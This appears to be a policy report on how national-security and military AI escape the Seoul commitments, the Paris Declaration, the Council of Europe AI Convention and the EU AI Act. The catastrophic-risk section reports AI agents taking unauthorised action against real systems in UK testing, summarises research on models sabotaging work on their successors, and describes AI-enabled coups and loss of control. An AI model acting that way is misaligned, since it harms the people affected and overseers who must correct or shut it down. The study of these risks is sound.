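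The Bletchley documents mention national security as something that AI might threaten. At a session on the summit's second day, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their countries undergo external evaluation. The statement does not mention security agencies as users whose own AI might need testing.

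Observers understood the summit's scope in much the same way. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the discussion of misuse as "primarily among non-state actors". In a House of Lords speech published as *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes praised Bletchley but said that it "did not involve defence".

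The committee whose report the Lords were debating had asked the government to apply the principles of the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, to AI in defence. In its February 2024 reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK government, 2024), the government called the principles "well aligned" with the Ministry of Defence's existing ethical principles and promised to "examine options for applying the principles more explicitly" when it next revised its policy. This answer suggests that Bletchley had not formally excluded defence, but also that the government did not think the principles applied to defence automatically.

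The same document contains the closest thing to a reason, although it concerns autonomous weapons rather than the summit. The government argued that the law of war was an effective framework for new military technology, and that the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the best place for negotiations. It also refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, explaining that campaigners might use one as the starting point for a ban, which would be "a threat to UK Defence interests". So the government preferred a specialised forum and wanted to avoid new restrictions. Either motive could have shaped the Bletchley agenda, but the documents do not establish that either did.

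The hosts' later actions are better evidence that the division was deliberate. Britain and South Korea ran the AI Seoul Summit on frontier AI in May 2024. In September, South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit on military AI, also in Seoul, and The Korea Times (2024) listed Britain among the four co-hosts, with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. Both governments clearly considered the two subjects suitable for international discussion, so leaving military AI out in May was a choice about where to discuss it. The September meeting, however, gave developers no duties comparable to those they had accepted in May.

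### Signatories close to a state

The argument for regulating companies assumes that a company and its government are separate. For some signatories this is only partly true.

The clearest example is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which developed the Falcon family of language models. The institute is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, and also works on cryptography, directed energy and autonomous robots. The UK government called all 16 original signatories "AI tech companies" when it announced the commitments, but the commitments themselves use the broader term "organisations".

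The Seoul commitments are supposed to leave states' own programmes alone, but the institute, which signed them, is a state laboratory, so they cover at least some models that a government builds. This weakens the claim that such promises suit only private business. If Abu Dhabi can let a public laboratory promise not to build a model that is too dangerous, other governments could make the same promise for their own laboratories.

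However, the safeguards in the text work poorly for such a signatory. A home government is supposed to offer an outside view when it tests a model or advises on thresholds. In the institute's case, the adviser and the developer are part of the same state, so sharing confidential information with the adviser provides much less scrutiny.

Companies can be close to governments in ways other than ownership. The chairman of G42, another Abu Dhabi signatory, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed China's Zhipu on a trade blacklist and accused it of helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu disputed. Several American and European signatories also sell to defence ministries. These ties don't mean that a company will ignore its promises, but a government that depends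 on a developer for its security has a reason to keep the developer working. That government would lose the most from a promised halt when the model was most useful.

### How far the companies had kept their promises by 2026

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. The 16 original signatories were to do so by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one, including G42 but not the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral or the three Chinese signatories.

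The twelve include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the four companies that the British paper predicted would lead the field, so on this measure the commitments worked for the developers that posed the greatest risk at the time. They worked less well for companies outside the United States, even though including those companies was supposed to be their main advantage over a law.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when doing so hurts the company. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise significantly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both companies explained their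 changes publicly, as the Seoul text requires. It is more doubtful that the new policies still honour the promise to halt, because companies cannot be relied on to stop at a threshold that shifts with what their competitors do.

Four major developers voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some observers at Seoul were sceptical of the new commitments made there. Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop told Infosecurity Magazine that they felt like "a classic case of empty promises", and Ivana Bartoletti, a Council of Europe expert on AI and human rights, wanted more progress on governance.

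Governments have continued to seek commitments from companies. In September 2026, leading technology companies met at the White House and signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

### Models made for government customers

Duties on companies can make up for the exclusion of states only if they apply when the customer is a state. The Seoul text has no exception for such customers, so a company that trains a frontier model for an intelligence service has promised to assess the model, set thresholds for it and withhold it if the risk is too high.

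However, the text lets companies take the customer into account, because a note at the end allows them to define thresholds by "deployment contexts", among other factors. A model that answers detailed questions about nerve agents might be far above the threshold if anyone can use it, but below it if access is limited to vetted staff who design antidotes at a defence laboratory. A company could supply the model to those staff without breaking its promise.

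Published frameworks already use this approach. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to give "trusted users" a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provided equivalent assurance. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats restricting access to trusted users as one way to reduce the risk of misuse. A security agency is an obvious candidate for trusted access under both provisions, although neither is written specifically for governments.

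In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies. The company said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refused less often when working with classified information. So a signatory can apply its safety process to a government model and still make it behave differently from the public version. This is reasonable, since an analyst who studies terrorist manuals needs a model that will read them, but it means that outsiders cannot infer much about the government version from tests of the public one.

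Even if every company applies its framework faithfully, the commitments only require companies to assess how a model might cause severe harm, such as mass casualties, not whether a government uses it lawfully. An intelligence service could search millions of private messages with a model that had passed every test. The frameworks therefore cannot replace the Framework Convention's rights to complain and to contest decisions.

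Company commitments also have a weakness after delivery, because a government that runs a model on its own closed network may be able to retrain it or remove safeguards without the developer's knowledge. The commitments cover how the company develops and deploys the model. A contract could limit what the customer does with it, but the commitments do not require such a contract.

The last provision concerns transparency. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, but they should share the sensitive details with trusted actors such as the home government. When the home government is also the customer, the only outsider with full information is a government that wants the model. Another part of that government, such as an AI safety institute, could provide a more independent check, but the text leaves that choice to the government.

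### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Governments and companies signed separate texts at Seoul, but they signed a single text in Paris on 9 November 2026, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The text cites the Seoul commitments as part of the earlier work it builds on.

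The Dutch version names nine heads of state or government, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries and includes a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI.

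Only five of the twenty Seoul signatories are on the Dutch list. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did China or the United States, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have accepted a text that their own government has not.

The Declaration gives some duties to everyone and others to one group. Its verbs vary in strength, and in several places the signatories only "recognize" or "acknowledge" a need.

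| Group | What it agrees or commits to do | What it only recognises or acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format; ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and warnings | The value of better reporting on serious incidents, and of exploring a mechanism for cooperation |
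| Governments ("policy makers") | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, without fear of retaliation | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers of frontier models | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; build in ways to shut models down; work towards clear governance with independent oversight | The danger of people removing a model's safeguards; the importance of continuous monitoring and internal testing |

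Developers have the most specific duties. Their shutdown mechanisms must also work during training and internal use, so the duty applies to a powerful model before the company sells it. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, still complained that the Declaration lacked means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that the Declaration sets no shared limits on risk, although the ministers at Seoul had wanted proposals for such limits by February 2025.

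The Declaration has no exclusion for military or national-security AI, and it does not repeat the Seoul ministers' phrase about commercially or publicly available models. It also does not define "developers of frontier models". A defence ministry that trained a frontier model would be a developer in the ordinary sense, and would have to disclose the model's known risks and be able to switch it off. But the signatures are divided between political leaders and companies, and policy makers have a separate role in the text. Most of the governments that signed would probably say the developers' duties were meant for the companies.

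The shared duties are not much harder for a government to meet. "Competent national authorities" set or recognise the safety standards, so a state could write its own standard for its security agencies or decide that none applied. It has to publish only "non-sensitive" findings. Governments might report an accident with a secret model to each other under the passage on incidents, but in that passage they only recognise the value of doing so.

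The whistleblower channels come closest to covering a state's own models. Governments committed to providing them for "employees and other relevant stakeholders" who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. This wording isn't limited to people who work for companies, so an engineer on a classified government project could plausibly claim the same protection, although national secrecy laws would still determine what the engineer could disclose and to whom.

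## The case against the exclusions

Human-rights bodies argue that a complete exemption was unnecessary because European law already lets governments put security first when they can justify it. Researchers on catastrophic risk argue that a state laboratory can misuse a powerful model, or lose control of one, just as a company can, and that secrecy leaves fewer people able to intervene.

### How human-rights law already treats security

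The first objection rests on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe. The ECHR protects some rights absolutely, such as the right not to be tortured. It lets states restrict others, including privacy (Article 8), free expression (Article 10) and peaceful assembly (Article 11). All three articles list national security among the permitted reasons.

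A restriction still has to pass the proportionality test. *Surveillance measures* (2025), a case-law guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, sets out three questions for surveillance cases: whether the state interfered with a right, whether it had a proper legal basis for doing so, and whether a democratic society needed the interference to protect a legitimate interest.

On the second question, a statute must do more than authorize secret surveillance. According to the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, a chapter of its handbook on AI and human rights, people must be able to find the law and learn from it when the authorities may use such surveillance. On the third question, governments have a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for judgment, in choosing how to protect national security, but they must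 provide effective guarantees against abuse because secret surveillance "may undermine or even destroy democracy under the cloak of defending it".

An intelligence service that runs an AI model over a city's phone records to find a bomb-maker's contacts interferes with the privacy of everyone in those records. If a published law allows such searches and specifies who may order them, the search probably meets the test of legality. Whether it is also necessary and proportionate depends on how serious the threat is, whether a narrower search would have worked, and what happens to the records afterwards. A real bomb plot could justify the search, but wanting to find out who leaked an embarrassing memo almost certainly would not.

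### Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Court applied this test to surveillance, one of a state's most secret activities. The case began after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed American and British surveillance programmes in 2013. Journalists and human-rights organisations believed that British intelligence had probably intercepted their communications, and they challenged three practices.

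The most important was bulk interception. An intelligence service first collects large volumes of communications, mostly international ones. It then filters them with search terms, which may be as specific as one person's email address. Analysts read what the filter returns, and the service keeps the useful material or shares it. The Court held that the intrusion on privacy grows with each step.

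According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber accepted on 25 May 2021 that states face many threats and that bulk interception does not in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights. But the judges required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and the operation must be supervised and then independently reviewed.

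The British system fell short in three ways. A government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications left out the categories of search terms. Staff could search for a particular person without first getting internal approval. The Court unanimously found that the system violated the right to privacy. It also found that the system violated freedom of expression because it did too little to protect journalists' confidential material.

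The second practice, obtaining data from telecoms companies, violated both rights as well. The Court upheld the third, asking foreign agencies for intercepted material, by 12 votes to 5. The applicants had claimed no damages, and the Court awarded them €91,000 for their costs in the Grand Chamber proceedings.

On the day of the judgment, the barrister Julian Milford wrote that states have wide discretion over what kind of interception system they need, but less over whether its safeguards are adequate (Milford, 2021). The judgment supports the critics' main point, since judges examined bulk surveillance in detail and found serious faults, yet left the government free to continue it with better controls.

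The case also shows the limits of relying on a court. The first application dates from September 2013, and the final judgment took more than seven years. By then Parliament had replaced the law, and the judgment covers only the old one. The challenge also depended on a leak, although not every challenge needs one. Under a Swedish case the Court decided on the same day, people can challenge a bulk-interception law without showing that they are personally at risk, if the remedies in their own country are limited. But they still need a law to challenge, and an agency can change the software it uses under an old law without announcing it.

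AI raises a further difficulty, because the judgment assumes that a service filters messages with search terms. A model that ranks messages by how suspicious they look may have no list of terms to put in a warrant application. Whoever authorised the operation would have to examine something else, such as what the model had learned to look for and how often it was wrong, and the judgment does not settle how to do this.

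However, the Court has already applied the same test to face recognition. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that the Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression when they used the technology to identify and arrest him. The handbook concludes from the case that states need detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, especially when it is used on live images.

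### What the critics asked for

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, made the argument most directly. Its position paper from the negotiations, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, points out that national courts have some discretion in weighing rights against security, but that the European Court of Human Rights has never allowed blanket exceptions. CINGO proposed that the drafters either leave national security out of the text, so that courts would weigh it as they do under other treaties, or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, subject to the usual test.

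The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) included a conditional clause on security and defence that was close to the second alternative. Ævarsdóttir, who had proposed the clause, called the blanket exemption for national security "completely unjustified" and objected to excluding defence on the same grounds.

The Assembly did not want to settle every military question in the Framework Convention. In a 2023 resolution, it had named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the right forum for rules on autonomous weapons. It evidently saw no conflict between negotiating weapons rules in that forum and applying the Framework Convention's human-rights duties to armed forces.

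It also proposed an article protecting whistleblowers and express powers for national oversight bodies to investigate and to act on complaints, both of which would have mattered for secret programmes. The treaty includes neither. The negotiators removed an article on whistleblowers that was in an earlier draft.

Other official bodies agreed with the main objection. Europe's national human-rights institutions told negotiators at the last session that the national-security exemption would leave a gap in protection. The Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to be based on law, necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International also opposed the exemption for research.

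The view from the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based organisation of judges and lawyers, comes from an article signed by a legal adviser and an intern, not a formal statement. Babická and Giacomin argue that a blanket exemption conflicts with the European Court of Human Rights' practice of balancing interests case by case, although they admit that the Court has given governments more leeway in some cases than in others. They mistakenly list freedom of religion among the rights that states may restrict for national security, but Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow restrictions on that ground. Correcting the mistake strengthens their argument, because it shows that the Convention distinguishes between rights even where security is at stake, which a blanket exemption does not do.

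### The reply that existing law still applies

Defenders answer that excluded AI is still subject to the law, as the Convention's explanatory report states for both security and defence. The European Commission (2025) repeated the point about security when it proposed that the EU conclude the Convention. The explanatory report also states that the Convention is not meant to create new human rights. If so, nobody loses a right when a government keeps its intelligence service outside the Convention.

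The reply is correct about rights. It is strongest in Europe, where people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, and weaker elsewhere. CINGO warned during the talks that states outside the Council of Europe would not be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights unless the new treaty included the convention's core standards. Five such states have since signed the treaty, and the court cannot hear cases against them.

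CINGO also drew the opposite conclusion from the defenders' premise that the Convention only adapts existing rights to AI. It argued that this left no reason to make an exception for security in this treaty alone. A government that already respects those rights should find the Convention's duties easy to accept. But the Convention also adds procedures, which intelligence services tend to resist.

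### What excluded AI escapes

The *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, 2024), the near-final text that governments sent to the Assembly, contains the procedures, and the adopted treaty keeps them. The table compares them with what the European Court of Human Rights already expects of secret surveillance.

| Procedure | Framework Convention | Strasbourg case law on surveillance |
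|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify, prevent and monitor risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; test systems before first use where appropriate (Article 16) | Assess necessity and proportionality at each stage of bulk interception |
| Documentation | Record the risks, and relevant information about the system and its use (Articles 14 and 16) | Clear rules for selecting, storing, sharing and destroying intercepted material |
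| Notice | Give affected people enough information to contest a decision, where appropriate; tell people when they are dealing with a machine (Articles 14 and 15) | The Court considers whether people learn of the surveillance and what remedies they have |
| Independent oversight | At least one independent body with the necessary powers and resources (Article 26) | Independent authorisation beforehand, then supervision and independent review |
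| Reporting | A report to the other parties within two years, then periodically (Article 24) | No equivalent |

Excluding national-security AI from the Convention weakens oversight least. For bulk interception, the case law is stricter than the Convention, which does not require anyone to authorise a system in advance. The exclusion does more to weaken safeguards on the software itself. Even if a court requires rules for handling intercepted messages, nobody may have to record how a model selects them or test whether it makes more mistakes with some languages than with others. The exclusion also removes international reporting entirely.

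Even these losses are smaller than they appear, because many of the duties are qualified. The duties on notice and testing apply "where appropriate", and the duty to provide remedies extends only as far as a state's other international obligations require. Ævarsdóttir and the human-rights institutions complained about such wording throughout the treaty. Their complaint is fair, but it implies that including security work would have achieved less than the campaign against the exemption suggests.

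The AI Act's duties are more specific, so its exclusion removes more protection. In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) point to two safeguards that a government can avoid by classifying a system as a national-security tool: the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public bodies must carry out before using a high-risk system, and the list of banned practices. Their examples of AI used for security include French algorithms that search communications data for signs of terrorism. In 2024 France authorised an experimental algorithm to look for foreign interference as well, and Prabu and Wisniak could not establish what safeguards apply to the expanded monitoring.

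They also describe two governments that invoked national security to protect software with no obvious connection to it. In Spain, a program called BOSCO decided who received help with electricity bills. The campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on security grounds. In 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. In Serbia, the equality commissioner asked to examine an algorithm used in social services, and the government gave the same reason for refusing.

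The cases show that officials are willing to stretch the term "national security", and in Spain it took seven years to correct them. They do not show that states are abusing the AI Act's exclusion, because neither government relied on the Act and Serbia is not an EU member.

Ending the exclusion would not end secrecy. The AI Act covers police and border AI, but *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, criticises the secrecy the Act allows around these systems.

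Some of the missing guidance now exists outside both instruments. The Council of Europe's handbook applies the case law to AI surveillance by police and security services. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* calls the handbook the first policy framework to address the "national security loophole", though ECNL helped to shape the text. The handbook will help officials who want to use AI lawfully, but it creates no new duties, so officials who would rather not document a system can ignore it.

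### Catastrophic risk in state laboratories

The human-rights objection concerns people whom an AI system watches or judges. Researchers who study catastrophic risk worry about a model that could cause mass casualties or escape human control, in which case a court judgment years later would be of little use.

The case against the exclusions starts with how developers make general-purpose AI models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires dangerous capabilities during training and passes them on to every system built on it. They define loss of control as covering systems that people cannot reliably control, correct or shut down, a definition that applies regardless of who owns the model. Their definition of weapons risk includes help to "state or non-state actors", whereas the ministers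 at Seoul gave only non-state actors as an example.

A government's own tests provide some evidence that AI models do not behave better when a state runs them. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. It had reason to publish them because it exists to study such risks, but an intelligence service has no comparable reason to publish its failures.

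Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describe the danger of secrecy in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally before any customer or regulator has seen them. A model with goals its developers did not intend could then sabotage research on its successors, or a few people could use a model to gain power unnoticed. The paper is about companies, but its argument also applies to a classified programme. Staff there may commit a crime by warning outsiders, and the programme may never release a product that others could test.

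In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar directly address how states use AI. They point out that anyone who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials to obey. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced enough of those people, this protection against coups would disappear. They want principles for governments' own use of advanced AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. Safety tests of the kind companies promised at Seoul would not be enough, because a model could refuse every question about nerve agents and still help a president ignore an election result.

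### What outsiders can find out

The study by Schwab and colleagues also shows how little outsiders can learn about state programmes. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, Japan and India. The researchers coded individual legal provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They treated a missing rule as a finding, which they could record only after searching all relevant official sources and putting the results to an outside expert.

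The researchers left out defence and national security because laws on AI frequently exempt these fields, which then come under separate rules that governments often do not publish. The absence of such rules from the public record therefore "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". If the researchers found no rule on reporting incidents in a country's civilian law, there probably was none, but finding no such rule for its army would not have shown whether one existed.

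This supports the complaint about secrecy but does not show that governments are careless. A defence ministry may have strict rules for its models or none, and even a diligent researcher cannot tell which. The study also omits the United States and China because they host the leading developers, although a dangerous state model is most likely to appear there.

Another of its findings weakens the case against the exclusions. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. In most of these places, a state laboratory that lost its exemption would be subject only to the few rules that apply to private developers.

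### Whether secrecy is compatible with safety

Defenders of the exclusions can acknowledge all the dangers and still reject outside scrutiny. Secrecy also protects people, because a published test report might help a thief choose which model to steal or help an enemy defeat it. Oversight doesn't have to be public or international either. In 1988 the US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board after safety problems had built up at ageing weapons plants. Its staff can enter secret sites run by the Energy Department, and the board publishes its recommendations to the department. A government could create a similar body for military AI without signing an international agreement.

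This is the best reply, because it offers an independent check without revealing secrets. But it depends on each government choosing to create such a body and to heed it. The American board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may reject. Other countries would also have to take a government's word that its inspectors were competent, even though an engineered disease or a model that copied itself across the internet would endanger their people too.

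Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher kind of outside check in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, by cyberattack or even by strikes on its data centres, and that this threat already restrains governments. The threat may restrain a large project that rivals can see, but it offers little protection against a small programme with poor safeguards. A government that fears sabotage also has another reason to hide its work.

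The existing instruments would do little about catastrophic risk even without their exclusions, a point both sides tend to overlook. The Framework Convention's risk assessments concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they set no limit on dangerous capabilities. The AI Act comes closer, with special duties for models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But those duties apply to companies that place models on the market. Even if the EU deleted Article 2(3), they would probably not cover a ministry that trained a model purely for its own use, so regulating that ministry would require a new duty written for governments.

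## Whether civilian and security AI can be told apart

Every exclusion requires someone to decide whether an AI system serves national security or something else. This is obvious for software that steers a missile but harder for a general-purpose model, because a developer can sell the same files to a hospital and to an army, and the files don't show what the buyer intends to do with them. The AI Act and the Framework Convention therefore base their exclusions mainly on a system's purpose, which works only if someone notices when that purpose changes.

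### One hypothetical model and four users

The following hypothetical example is set in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply, and assumes the Convention is in force by then.

A developer in an EU country sells a frontier model that can read documents and compare photographs. The developer has signed the Seoul commitments, and the country has endorsed the Political Declaration. A contractor adapts the model for the defence ministry, which uses it to assess possible targets. The ministry gives a copy to the civilian intelligence service, which uses it to search intercepted messages for foreign spies. The service later passes the system to the border police, who use it to choose which travellers to question.

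| User | EU AI Act | Framework Convention | Seoul commitments | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers | Applies to the model and to products built on it | Applies, through the AI Act | Cover the developer | Does not apply |
| Defence ministry | Adapted system excluded | Does not apply | Cover the developer, not the contractor | Applies, without legal force |
| Intelligence service | Adapted system excluded | Optional, and the EU is unlikely to apply it | Cover the developer, not the service | Probably does not apply |
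| Border police | Applies, with high-risk duties | Applies, through the AI Act | Cover the developer, not the police | Applies only if the force is military |

The commercial sale triggers the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A frontier model probably also counts as posing systemic risk. In that case the developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. (The July 2026 wording is in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.) A company that builds a recruitment tool on the model has separate duties for the tool. The Declaration is irrelevant at this point because no armed force is involved.

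The contractor's version is supplied exclusively for defence, so Article 2(3) of the AI Act and Article 3(4) of the Convention both exclude it. Only the Declaration, whose measures are not legally binding, addresses the ministry's use.

Moving the system to the intelligence service changes little under the AI Act, whose exclusion covers military, defence and national-security purposes together. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the similar example of an intelligence agency, or a private operator working for it, that may use live face recognition to gather intelligence, although the Act tightly restricts police use of it in public places. The Declaration no longer applies because the service is not a military organisation, and the developer's Seoul promises do not cover what a customer does with its own copy. None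 of the four instruments therefore sets binding rules for this use.

National law may still regulate intelligence services' use of AI. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, point out that a Dutch statute requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithmic models. They consider these duties close to some of the AI Act's requirements, but doubt that every European service works under comparable rules.

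The border police's use of the system brings it back under the AI Act, since border control is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the guidelines, the police must verify that the system complies before they use it. They may also take on a supplier's duties, which Article 25 gives to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. They would then need records of how the contractor trained and tested the system, which the Act did not require the contractor to keep.

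Constantino and van der Linden agree that a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk and would need the EU's CE marking, which certifies that a product meets EU rules, but they ask what guarantees that anyone will obtain it. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, quoted in Besliu's *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), raises the related objection that by the time a system reaches civilian use, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or what they assumed.

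The example becomes harder if the intelligence service keeps the system and sends the border police a daily list of names, so that the police use a list rather than an AI system. If the service produced the list to help with ordinary border checks, its purpose was not exclusively national security and the Act should apply. If the service was looking for spies who might cross the border, the exclusion holds. The software, the list and the questioning at the border could be identical in both cases.

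### National security and police work

The guidelines help somewhat with the boundary by repeating the definition of national security from *La Quadrature du Net* and adding two examples of what later judgments have placed outside it, road safety and the organisation of the courts. Few governments would have claimed that either was a matter of national security. Terrorism is harder to classify because the definition includes it and police also investigate it as a crime.

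Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article shows how much national security and public security overlap. EU law describes public security in terms similar to those it uses for national security, as protection against serious threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The Court of Justice distinguishes the two partly by time. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while the risk to public security is general and permanent.

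A judge can apply this test to a particular surveillance order, but a supplier can't apply it to a product because nobody knows at the time of sale how serious future threats will be. Vogiatzoglou also expects some governments to stretch the definition of national security to cover border management.

Under the guidelines' more practical test for the police, the Act applies whenever AI is used to prevent, detect or investigate crime, including threats to public security. On this reading, border police searching for a terrorist are doing police work, and calling the search a matter of national security would not exempt it. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, are also covered. But the guidelines are not binding, and by their own terms only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

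The Convention's national-security exemption is broader than the AI Act's. The Convention classifies dual-use systems by what they are "intended to be used for", and under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, police work is not covered when national-security interests are at stake. The same search for a terrorist could therefore be covered by the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, but exempt under the Convention. EU countries would in practice have to follow the stricter reading because they are bound by the AI Act anyway, while a party outside the EU would have only the Convention's looser test.

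Under the report, systems that emerge from exempt research should also comply in their design and development, but the paragraphs on national security and defence have no equivalent sentence. A former military system is covered once the border police use it, but it is less clear that anyone must examine how it was made.

### Whether Article 2(3) exempts models

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes "AI systems", and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained component, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. The European Commission uses this distinction to explain how the Act applies to AI agents.

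Taken literally, the exclusion for military, defence and national-security systems does not cover models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the paragraph defining the Act's scope names both AI systems and general-purpose models. The two research exclusions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), also refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the legislators evidently knew how to exempt models.

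However, the first sentence of Article 2(3) protects the member states' national-security competences "in any event", without mentioning systems or models. A government could argue that EU supervision of a model built for its intelligence services would interfere with those competences. The literal reading also produces an odd result, since the Act would not cover a finished targeting system but would require a company to report to the AI Office on the model inside it.

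For most models the dispute doesn't matter. A developer with a model on general sale has to comply because it has civilian customers, and it keeps those duties when an army buys the same model. A ministry that trains a model for its own use probably has no such duties, because it does not place the model on the market.

Adapting a model seldom creates a new one in the legal sense. Under separate Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The contractor in the example would almost certainly use far less.

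The remaining case is a model that a company develops only for security customers. A sale to a ministry is still a commercial supply, so the wording supports applying the model duties, as do the 2020 judgments on laws that impose duties on companies. However, the first sentence of Article 2(3) and the legislators' general aim support an exemption. The guidelines on prohibited practices do not resolve this, because the prohibitions concern systems rather than models. Until a court decides, the developer of such a model cannot safely assume that it is exempt.

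The Convention avoids the problem by regulating activities. Its explanatory report includes building models and fine-tuning existing ones among the activities in an AI system's lifecycle. A party may therefore exclude both the training and the use of a model for national security.

### A theory of why look-alike technologies resist agreement

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a general explanation of why some arms-control talks fail. Nearly every military technology has a civilian version, so dual use alone cannot explain the failures. Vaynman and Volpe instead look at how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

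An arms-control agreement has to let each side see enough to detect cheating without letting inspectors learn other secrets. Detecting cheating requires closer inspection when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and closer inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. When both are true, negotiators have no acceptable way to check compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

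| | Used for a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements faced few technical obstacles | Warships: agreements were possible, with little or no inspection |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements needed intrusive inspections, which states accepted | Satellites from the 1970s: talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

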